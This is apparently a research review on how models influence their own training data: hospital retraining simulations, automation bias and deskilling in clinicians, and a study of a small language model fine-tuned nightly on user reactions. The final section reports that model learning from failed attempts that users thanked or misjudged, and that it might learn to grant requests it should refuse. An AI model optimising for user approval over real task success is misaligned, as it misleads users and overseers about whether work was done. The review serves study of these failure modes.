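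The simulated corrections were spread randomly across all the false alarms, while the stricter threshold removed only borderline ones and left the model's most confident errors in place. Real doctors are more likely to miss errors they would have made themselves, so their corrections would probably protect the next model less than the simulated ones did, though Adam and colleagues didn't test this.

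They tested several ways of cleaning the data. In the 2020 study, the best was to discard the records of all new patients the model had predicted would die, including those who survived. Randomly discarding enough recorded deaths to restore the original death rate worked nearly as well. Discarding the predicted deaths the model was least confident about worked worse than discarding at random.

In 2022, they tried three methods of finding individual mislabelled records, such as checking whether leaving a record out improved the model. They tested these on two other datasets, on personal income and credit risk. On the income data, all three methods detected random labelling errors better than chance, but they were worse at detecting errors that came from the model's own predictions. On the credit data, none of them detected the model's errors better than chance. On the hospital data, discarding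 every flagged patient again worked best.

When flagged patients are discarded, the only new deaths left in the training data are those the model failed to predict, so it learns less and less from the patients it was built to recognise. In the 2020 study, discarding these patients raised the AUC even without a feedback loop, so the benefit may be partly specific to that dataset.

Adam and colleagues also proposed treating it as a warning sign if the model correctly predicts a larger share of the recorded deaths after deployment. A hospital would normally see this as progress, and it could be, but a feedback loop produces the same pattern because the model's false alarms turn into deaths it seems to have predicted.

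In both studies, the researchers programmed the recorded outcomes to come to agree with the model's errors. The simulated clinicians' own judgement never changes, so as the model's false-positive rate rises above theirs, the model makes more and more mistakes that they wouldn't have made alone. The simulations therefore show how the records can agree more with the model while its errors become less like those of unaided people.

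### Successful warnings in 130,000 patients

Vaid and colleagues simulated averted outcomes, which they call label inversions, using records of 130,000 patients from the same Boston hospital and from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. The simulation's main setting is the effective intervention rate, the share of correct alarms that lead to care that prevents the predicted event. If a model correctly warns about 100 patients and the rate is 5%, five of them avoid the outcome because of the warning.

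Vaid and colleagues divided intensive care records into ten periods and, after each one, retrained a model that predicted deaths. They always set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, fell from 44% to 27%. Performance stabilised after two or three rounds. According to I.M. Matters (2023), the version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* gives a relative loss in specificity of 9% to 39% after one retraining.

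This drop is surprisingly large for so few averted deaths. Among patients with a 40% risk of dying, preventing 5% of the deaths lowers the recorded risk only to 38%. Part of the explanation may be that Vaid and colleagues also simulated neglect by staff, changing the outcome to death in 1% of the cases where the model correctly predicted survival.

If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, a 5% effective intervention rate prevents four or five deaths, and neglect adds about four among patients the model rated as safe. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the developers have to lower the threshold enough to flag some of these patients, which also flags many survivors. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages the model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures combine the two effects.

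The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example of the 1,000 patients. Vaid and colleagues tried adding an input that showed whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction, and tried removing the patients for whom staff had acted. Each change mostly restored one measure of performance but not specificity.

A model can also contaminate other models' training data. Of 1,074 deaths in the Mount Sinai training data, 404 followed an acute kidney injury. In a simulation, a model that predicted kidney injuries prevented 18 of these deaths at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and 185 at 50%. A new model trained to predict death then had a specificity of 58% in the first case and 54% in the second, compared with 63% without the kidney model. This time, the new model tended to overestimate risk.

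When hospitals use several models at once, acting on one prediction can make another out of date. In one simulation, a kidney model and a mortality model each made 23,053 predictions. When staff acted on 10% of the correct predictions, just over 100 of each model's predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, the number rose to about 5,800 for the kidney model and 7,000 for the mortality model.

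None of these failures involves human and machine errors becoming more alike. The simulated doctors only act on predictions or ignore them, so they have no error pattern of their own.

### The early-warning system in Toronto

The simulations don't show how often doctors act on warnings or how often doing so changes the outcome. Colacci, Adam and colleagues estimated both in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They studied CHARTwatch, an early-warning system used at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020, and wanted to find out whether the hospital should retrain it.

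CHARTwatch predicts which patients on the general medical wards will deteriorate. *From compute to care* explains that it runs every hour on patients' demographic data, laboratory results and vital signs, and assigns each patient to a risk group. High-risk alerts go straight to the phones of the ward doctors and the charge nurse. The charge nurse also receives a list of all patients by email twice a day.

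Colacci and colleagues studied 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. When they agreed, they were more likely to take further action. These clinicians disputed a third of the alerts, whereas Adam and colleagues' main simulation assumed complete trust. The 36 expected alerts may also have had little effect, since staff already knew that those patients were in danger.

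The researchers then simulated retraining at effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, assuming that the model detects 70% of the patients who would deteriorate. They considered 10% closest to what they had observed. At that rate, if 100 patients would deteriorate without the system, the model flags 70 and intervention prevents 7 of them from deteriorating, so the records show 93 deteriorations. At 50%, intervention prevents 35 deteriorations, and the contamination is five times as large.

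For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues found that contamination changed the AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that these changes added up over time. Five retrainings just below that limit could therefore lower the AUC by nearly 10%. The change at a single retraining is much smaller than the loss of 0.08 that Vaid and colleagues found at an even lower effective intervention rate. The patients, predicted outcomes and simulation rules all differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the simulated neglect.

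This is the best evidence here on how strong contamination is in practice, because one of its main assumptions comes from a working hospital. It is still a simulation of retraining, reported on a poster. Its main result is a change in AUC, which can miss the kind of damage Adam and colleagues found. If treatment lowers the recorded risk of all high-risk patients by a similar proportion, the model may rank patients almost as well as before while sending far fewer alerts.

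The effective intervention rate is uncertain too. A chart shows what doctors did and how the patient fared, but not what would have happened without the alert. Even if reviewers could identify which alerts prevented a deterioration, finding 10 in a sample of 100 would fit a true rate of roughly 5% to 18%.

*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes whether clinicians use a prediction, what they decide, and whether the patient receives the treatment, steps that a single rate combines. If clinicians look at 80% of the correct alerts, decide to treat in half of those cases, deliver 90% of those treatments, and the treatment works 30% of the time, the effective intervention rate is about 11%. A better treatment could double this rate, and with it the contamination of the retraining data, even if clinicians' trust in the model stayed the same.

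Colacci and colleagues also tried removing potentially contaminated outcomes before retraining, by dropping every patient who had received an alert but hadn't deteriorated. They concluded that this may help reduce the contamination, but most of those alerts may have been false alarms. Suppose CHARTwatch flags 210 patients, 70 of whom would deteriorate without an alert, and care prevents 7 of those cases. The method would remove 147 patients, only 7 of whom have misleading records. The 63 flagged patients left in the data all deteriorated, so the new model could learn that such patients nearly always deteriorate, when only one in three would without alerts. Discarding all flagged patients, as Adam and colleagues did, avoids that distortion but also removes the 63 real deteriorations.

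Using records from wards without the system could avoid this choice. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes how Verma and colleagues evaluated CHARTwatch using 13,649 general-medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to specialist wards without alerts. Such wards resemble Liley and colleagues' hold-out set, but patients were not assigned to them at random and may deteriorate for different reasons than general-medicine patients.

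A hospital could also compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 30%, a patient with an estimated risk of 31% is much like one with 29%, but only the first triggers an alert, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold shows the alerts' effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that are updated while in use. The standard version doesn't account for earlier patients' outcomes affecting later patients' treatment through the updates.

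The CHARTwatch study doesn't test whether staff and model errors converged, because clinicians gave their opinions only after receiving the alerts. Studies of radiologists and other professionals more directly address the separate question of whether clinicians' own skill changes.

### Updates without a feedback loop

Updating can make a model better or worse even when its predictions have no influence on care. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar. Glucose sensors recorded the outcome and nobody acted on the predictions, so the data could not be distorted by false alarms that people accepted as correct or by episodes that were prevented because of a prediction.

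Training on all the earlier data, or on a random sample of it, gave the best and most stable results. Training only on the latest batch made performance fluctuate and widened the differences between groups of patients. Adam and colleagues had also found that training on the latest year alone was a poor choice. The diabetes results suggest that training only on the latest data can make a model unstable even when the data are clean, so instability doesn't by itself show that a hospital has a feedback loop.

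*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) found that some simulated updates at two American academic centres, which added mostly laboratory results, made models miss more of the patients who needed an alert. A hospital might blame such a loss on contamination from outcomes that earlier alerts had helped prevent, because that would also cause missed alerts. It could distinguish the two causes by testing the old and new models on patients whose care neither model had influenced.

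Retraining can also help. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on emergency-department data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then tested it on records from the next six years. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Most of the original model's decline occurred between 2020 and 2022.

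However, admission is partly a decision by the hospital's own staff. If they wrongly send a patient home, a model that predicted this is scored as correct, and retraining may teach it to repeat the mistake. The rise from 0.875 to 0.893 shows that the model became better at predicting what staff would do. Checking whether it also learned their errors would require an independent judgement of which patients had needed a bed.

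## Radiologists, endoscopists and child-welfare screeners working with a fallible tool

The simulations of hospital retraining used assumptions about how often clinicians leave a model's mistake uncorrected. Researchers can measure this by observing professionals who work with a tool that makes known errors and doesn't learn from its users. Most such studies show either whether people copied an error while using the tool or whether their unaided judgement changed, but not both.

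### Planted errors in mammograms

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six breast radiologists copied an AI. The radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between readings. They worked alone the first time, with the AI's recommendations the second time, and the third time also with heatmaps highlighting the parts of each image that had most influenced the AI. The recommendations used categories like those of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly shifted the recommendation by one category, making it wrong but plausible.

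The radiologists saw half of the altered recommendations before deciding. For the other half, they gave their own reading first and could then revise it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often they ended up following the wrong recommendation:

| When the radiologist saw the recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before their own reading (automation bias) | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
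| After their own reading (anchoring) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The anchoring figures are better evidence of copying, because in those cases the radiologists gave the right answer and then abandoned it after seeing the recommendation. Reading the image first hardly protected them. A radiologist who sees the recommendation first may choose the wrong category for other reasons, since radiologists working alone were wrong about 14% of the time even on the unaltered mammograms.

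The heatmaps seem to have halved both kinds of error, but their effect may be smaller. In the adjusted analysis, heatmaps multiplied the odds of automation bias by 0.56, which would lower a rate of 36.1% only to about 24%. The radiologists also saw the heatmaps only after reading every mammogram twice, which had given them time to notice that the AI made mistakes.

The planted errors may have made the heatmaps more useful than usual. If a heatmap still showed what had led the AI to its original recommendation, it could contradict the altered recommendation. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap is more likely to highlight the feature that misled the AI, which may also mislead a radiologist.

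Without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7% of cases (25 of 60) and the most experienced in 30.0% (18 of 60). Each group had only two members, so one unusually trusting person could account for the difference. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI erred far more often than a real product would, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often radiologists copy errors in ordinary screening.

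An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists found a larger effect of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed them 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish the system's credibility, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

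These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because the higher figures include the benefit of correct ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, correct suggestions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

### Cancers that nobody looks for

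A wrong suggestion can also affect how carefully people look. Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of people reading mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Their eyes also settled on these images less often and for less time.

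For every 100 cancers that the AI misses, those medians mean that the reader would also miss 29 when working alone but 61 after seeing the AI's output, so shared errors double even though the AI hasn't changed.

False alarms seem to have hurt performance less than missed cancers did. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the eye-tracking work, Taib and colleagues link the drop in performance to the cancers the AI missed. On images with false alarms, the average fixation shortened only from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. A false alarm gives the reader a specific place to check, but to catch a cancer the AI missed, the reader has to search the whole image.

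These results concern decisions made with the tool's help. The radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study worked without the tool only in the first phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided readings had changed by the end.

### Fewer growths found with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy provides better evidence on unaided judgement. Endoscopists guide a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had started using it.

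The centres introduced the tool in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and after that it was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when staff were getting used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

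Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The tool was off during all of these examinations, so the endoscopists can't have been copying it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on. If that habit carried over to examinations without AI, endoscopists would miss more growths.

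### Objections to the Polish result

The two periods had different patients, and the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients examined without AI in the second period included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

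Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Shorter inspections could lower detection even if skill stayed the same. Zhou also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, at 12.1 percentage points.

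With the AI on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they found before they had the tool. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection rates by about a fifth. A similar benefit would have raised the Polish rate to about 34%. Perhaps the endoscopists had become less careful with the tool as well as without it. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the drop without AI was not due to lost skill.

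The drop is also less clear on other measures. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

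| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists seemed to keep some of their improvement, but it disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Any remaining effect would also be hard to interpret, because these endoscopists had well over a year of extra practice between the first phase and the last.

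The experienced group's drop from 28.3% to 27.2% could easily be due to chance. But the confidence interval also includes a fall to about 23%, so the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland.

Both results could also be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. Such fading would fit a change in effort or attention better than a loss of ability. Even a temporary effect matters to a hospital if its staff use AI on most days and the tool occasionally breaks down.

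*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection without AI didn't decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates maintained them. But Pedersen and colleagues note that people may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a decline caused by the tool. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group says that studies of this question differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

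### Lost skill and shared errors

Even if AI did make the Polish endoscopists worse, their errors may not have become more like the tool's. Suppose 100 patients each have one growth. The tool misses 20 of them, and an endoscopist working alone also misses 20, including 4 that the tool misses. Kappa, the measure of error consistency, is 0. A year later, the endoscopist misses 30. Kappa could rise, fall or stay at 0, depending on which ten growths they have started to miss.

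| The ten additional misses | Misses shared with the tool | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 6 | 0 |
| Only growths the tool would find | 4 | −0.11 |
| Only growths the tool would also miss | 14 | 0.42 |

The endoscopist is equally inaccurate in all three cases. If they have stopped looking for the kind of growth the tool usually marks, their errors become less like the tool's. The endoscopist and the tool still complement each other when the tool is on, but when it is off, ten more patients go home with an undetected growth. If the endoscopist can no longer spot growths that the tool also misses, switching the tool on won't help the patients who have them.

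Budzyń and colleagues counted the patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma. To learn whose errors the additional misses resembled, researchers would need to run the tool on video of the examinations that were done without AI, and have experts review the same video for growths that both the endoscopist and the tool had missed.

### Randomised trials of taking AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In each trial, the researchers assigned people at random and gave everyone the same test, so differences between patients can't explain a drop in performance.

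In the first trial, participants worked on 12 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5, which already had the correct solutions, and the other worked alone. The first group then lost access to the AI without warning, and both groups got the same three further problems. The group that had had access solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

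The trial by Liu and colleagues had a flawed exclusion rule. It removed people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by asking the AI for the answers. The rule removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably better at fractions to begin with.

In the second trial, everyone therefore first took a short test without AI, which determined who was excluded. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant. In a third trial, which used reading-comprehension questions, the AI group answered 76% correctly after losing access to AI, while the control group answered 89% correctly.

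In the fraction trials, the AI had the correct solutions, so participants had no machine errors to learn. Their performance without help still suffered. In Vicente and Matute's experiment with tissue samples, by contrast, people kept making the same mistake as the AI after it was switched off.

About half of the gap in each fraction trial came from skipped problems and the rest from wrong answers. People are unlikely to have forgotten how to work with fractions in a session of about 15 minutes. The control group had just practised on its own and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so it may have learned more. The AI group may also have become less willing to make an effort. Neither explanation involves losing an established skill, such as that of an endoscopist with 28 years of experience.

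How people used the AI may also matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done similarly well on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so more motivated people may have preferred hints.

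The trials have other limits as a guide to professional work. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day or grown with months of use.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Professionals don't always follow a tool when it is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a concern about a child, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records. The county investigates reports with the highest scores by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

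A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores, which let them test whether screeners were following the number on the screen. Suppose two reports both showed a score of 18, but the correct score was 18 for one and 9 for the other. Screeners who relied only on the displayed score would be equally likely to send either report for investigation.

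The child-welfare screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

Besides the score, the screeners knew what the caller had alleged, which the model didn't use, and they could look up the family's history in county records. A fault in calculating the score didn't change what the caller had said. If the caller described a minor problem and the records showed little cause for concern, a score of 18 would look odd.

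In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have calculated without the fault, whether or not it correctly predicted the danger to the child. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction, and the study can't show whether screeners would notice that as well. The screeners also didn't record a decision before seeing each score, so it is unclear whether using the tool had changed their own judgement.

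### What separates correcting from copying

A radiologist who reads a mammogram with AI has less independent information than the Allegheny screeners, because the AI has analysed the same image. Correcting the AI depends on how well the radiologist can interpret that image. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test of this with nine readers of brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and some of the AI's false alarms marked harmless variations that look similar. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

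All the readers could look at the spot the AI had marked, but the inexperienced ones evidently found it harder to tell whether the AI was right. A similar difference appeared among trainee radiologists in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). The trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when a language model's cancer-risk estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy dropped among early-stage trainees but stayed stable among advanced ones. Yet even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, so expertise alone isn't enough to prevent these errors.

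*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises earlier research in which automation bias increased as verification became more complex. This may be why missed cancers, which take a full search to find, affected Taib and colleagues' readers more than false alarms did. A tool can therefore be safe for one task and risky for another where it is equally accurate but its errors are harder to check.

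Telling people that advice comes from an AI doesn't always make them more likely to copy it. In the emotion-judgement experiment, people switched their answers far more often when they believed their partner was an AI. But the same summary describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whatever the label.

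People who change their answer after seeing an AI's output may have rechecked the evidence rather than copied the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings in this situation. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Someone in the first group has looked at the evidence again, and so could still reject a false alarm.

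When trainees kept their reading but became more or less confident in it, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. If the trainee and the AI have made the same mistake, the AI's agreement can make the trainee more confident in it without adding any evidence. This added confidence makes the error harder to correct, but it would not show up in a count of changed answers.

Whether people notice a tool's errors may also depend on where the errors come from. The fault in Allegheny had nothing to do with how screeners think, so they had no particular reason to find the wrong scores plausible. If a model were trained on their past decisions, its errors might seem plausible to them more often. None of these studies tested a tool that had learned its mistakes from the people checking it.

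## A language model fine-tuned every night on its user's reactions

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a language model that trained every night on its own work from that day. In some versions, the training used the user's reactions to select what to learn, whereas the mammogram and colonoscopy tools didn't learn from the professionals who used them. Kongsilp ran the rounds of training in sequence, while the knapsack experiment used separate groups of people to infer how repeated retraining would unfold. Most of Kongsilp's 127 runs lasted two weeks, and six lasted a year.

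### Thirty tasks a day

The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. In most of the experiments it worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. It received a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, then searched and clicked until it bought something or had taken 15 steps. The benchmark scored each purchase by how well the product's type, features, options and price matched the request.

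Each day the model attempted 30 new tasks, and a simulated user reacted to every attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to train on. Overnight, fine-tuning made the model more likely to repeat the steps in those attempts and in some chosen on previous days. The next morning, the model usually took a test of 50 tasks that it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100.

When the judge knew the true outcome of each attempt, the exam score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Nearly all of this gain came from learning to finish a purchase rather than from choosing better products. Before training, the model bought something on 19% of the exam tasks and ran out of steps on most of the others. Its purchases scored 67 points on average, and 19% of 67 is about 13. After two weeks it bought something on 99% of the tasks, and those purchases averaged 63 points.

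### Who decides which attempts were good

A released system rarely has access to the true outcome, so Kongsilp tested judges that worked without it. In some runs, the model judged its own attempts, with or without the user's comment. In others, a separate small model judged them from the user's reaction. It was given the request, the user's words and what the user did next, but never the attempt or its result.

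Kongsilp built three versions of the reader. The early version learned from one dataset of labelled chat reactions. The lenient version learned from a larger model's labels on a wider range of conversations. The strict version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict.

There were also two simulated shoppers. The plain one either said nothing or used a fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. The realistic one could also thank the model for trying, complain politely, answer vaguely or move on without comment.

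| What chose the lessons | Simulated shopper | Average score on day 14 | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63 | All about the same |
| Model's own judgement | Plain | 27 | Averaged 55 on day 7 |
| Model's own judgement, with the user's comment | Plain | 23 | Averaged 45 on day 7 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 | Three at 54–61, two at 14–19 |
| Early reader | Plain | 40 | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
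| Lenient reader | Realistic | 23 | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| Strict reader | Realistic | 45 | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |
| Nothing (no training) | Plain | 14 | All close to the starting score |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then lost most of their gains. Kongsilp let five such runs, in which the model also saw the user's comments, continue for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at the starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended at 5. A single year-long run with true outcomes ended at 61.

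Between 17% and 47% of the self-judged lessons were failed attempts, which may explain the decline. But among these runs alone, the share of failed lessons was only weakly related to the final score. Part of the gap could also come from another difference in training. When any judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model tried again with a hint, and a successful second try became extra training data.

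### How a thank-you became a lesson

The loafers request comes from the first day of one of the runs with the lenient reader. The model bought nothing, but the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!", and left. The reader gave this reaction 100, its highest score, with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example.

The shopper was only thanking the model for its effort, but the reader mistook this for approval of the result. Overnight training then taught the model to repeat a series of searches and clicks that never led to a purchase.

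A single failure that the user thanked the model for could do a lot of damage, because runs with a reader had at most six lessons on the first night. Each step also counted as a separate training example. An attempt without a purchase could last 15 steps, while a typical lesson took three or four, so one such failure could count as much as about four purchases and make up most of that night's training data.

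The damage then compounded. The realistic shopper gave up about half the time when the model bought nothing, so a model that never bought anything would get around 15 give-ups a day. In a later test, the lenient reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, the model would learn from about two more failures every day as if they were successes, and would have hardly any real successes to offset them.

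Three of the five runs collapsed to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night and never recovered. In those runs, 96% to 100% of the lessons were failed attempts. Kongsilp then repeated the experiment, weighting every lesson equally regardless of its number of steps and training only after the model had collected five new lessons. Two of the five runs still collapsed.

### A stricter reader runs short of lessons

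The strict reader scored a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored thanks for effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence. These distinctions are hard even for a much larger model. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data had written some of the reactions to sound politely unhappy or sarcastic, but it labelled about half of those as approval.

Kongsilp had both readers judge 2,622 reactions recorded in the earlier runs. The strict reader mistook only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, but it recognised 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the lenient reader. The test favoured the strict reader, because Kongsilp had built that reader after seeing the collapses and had included a reply almost identical to the loafers reply in its labelling guide.

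For two weeks, four of the five runs with the strict reader did nearly as well as the runs with true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from one give-up on the first night. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures.

They had been learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the runs with true outcomes. Having so few lessons could explain the decline, but runs with the early reader had at most seven lessons in two weeks, and most of them kept their gains for that long. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. If scores faded even then, the shortage of lessons would be enough to explain the decline.

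### Failed lessons and final scores

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score.

The correlation overstates how much harm the failed lessons caused. A collapsed model produces only failures, so a low score also leads to failed lessons. The runs with true outcomes also strengthen the correlation, since they had no failed lessons and all ended at 60 to 63. Without those runs, the correlation was −0.61.

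The first night gives better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one never learned anything and ended at 6. The comparison is imperfect because the runs used different readers and shoppers, but learning from failed attempts probably caused most of the collapses.

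### Customers who can't see the outcome

The simulated shopper always knew whether a purchase was right. To see what happens when the user doesn't know, Kongsilp tested the strict reader on τ²-bench, a benchmark where the model acts as a customer-service agent. The agent changes bookings and orders in a database that customers never see, and the benchmark checks the database afterwards. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. Two sizes of Qwen3 each served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days, with three runs per condition.

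One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The reader gave this conversation a score of 100 with 99% confidence. Across all these runs, the reader accepted 444 conversations as lessons, but only 89 of them (20%) had succeeded.

A better reader could have caught the loafers mistake but not this one, because the customer sincerely believed the flights were cancelled and nothing in their message showed otherwise.

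Customers sometimes thank an agent that has failed them. Learning from their thanks can ruin a weak agent while hardly affecting a strong one, because a larger share of the thanks a weak agent receives follow failures. In conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. At those rates, if an agent completes 11% of its retail tasks, as the larger model did at the start, about half of the conversations that end in approval are failures. If it completes 90%, only about 1% are.

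On airline tasks the pattern was reversed, and customers expressed approval after 30% of failures but only 6% of successes. This is probably partly because the correct response to some airline requests is to refuse them, and customers have little reason to thank an agent for a refusal. An agent trained on such reactions could learn to grant requests it should refuse.

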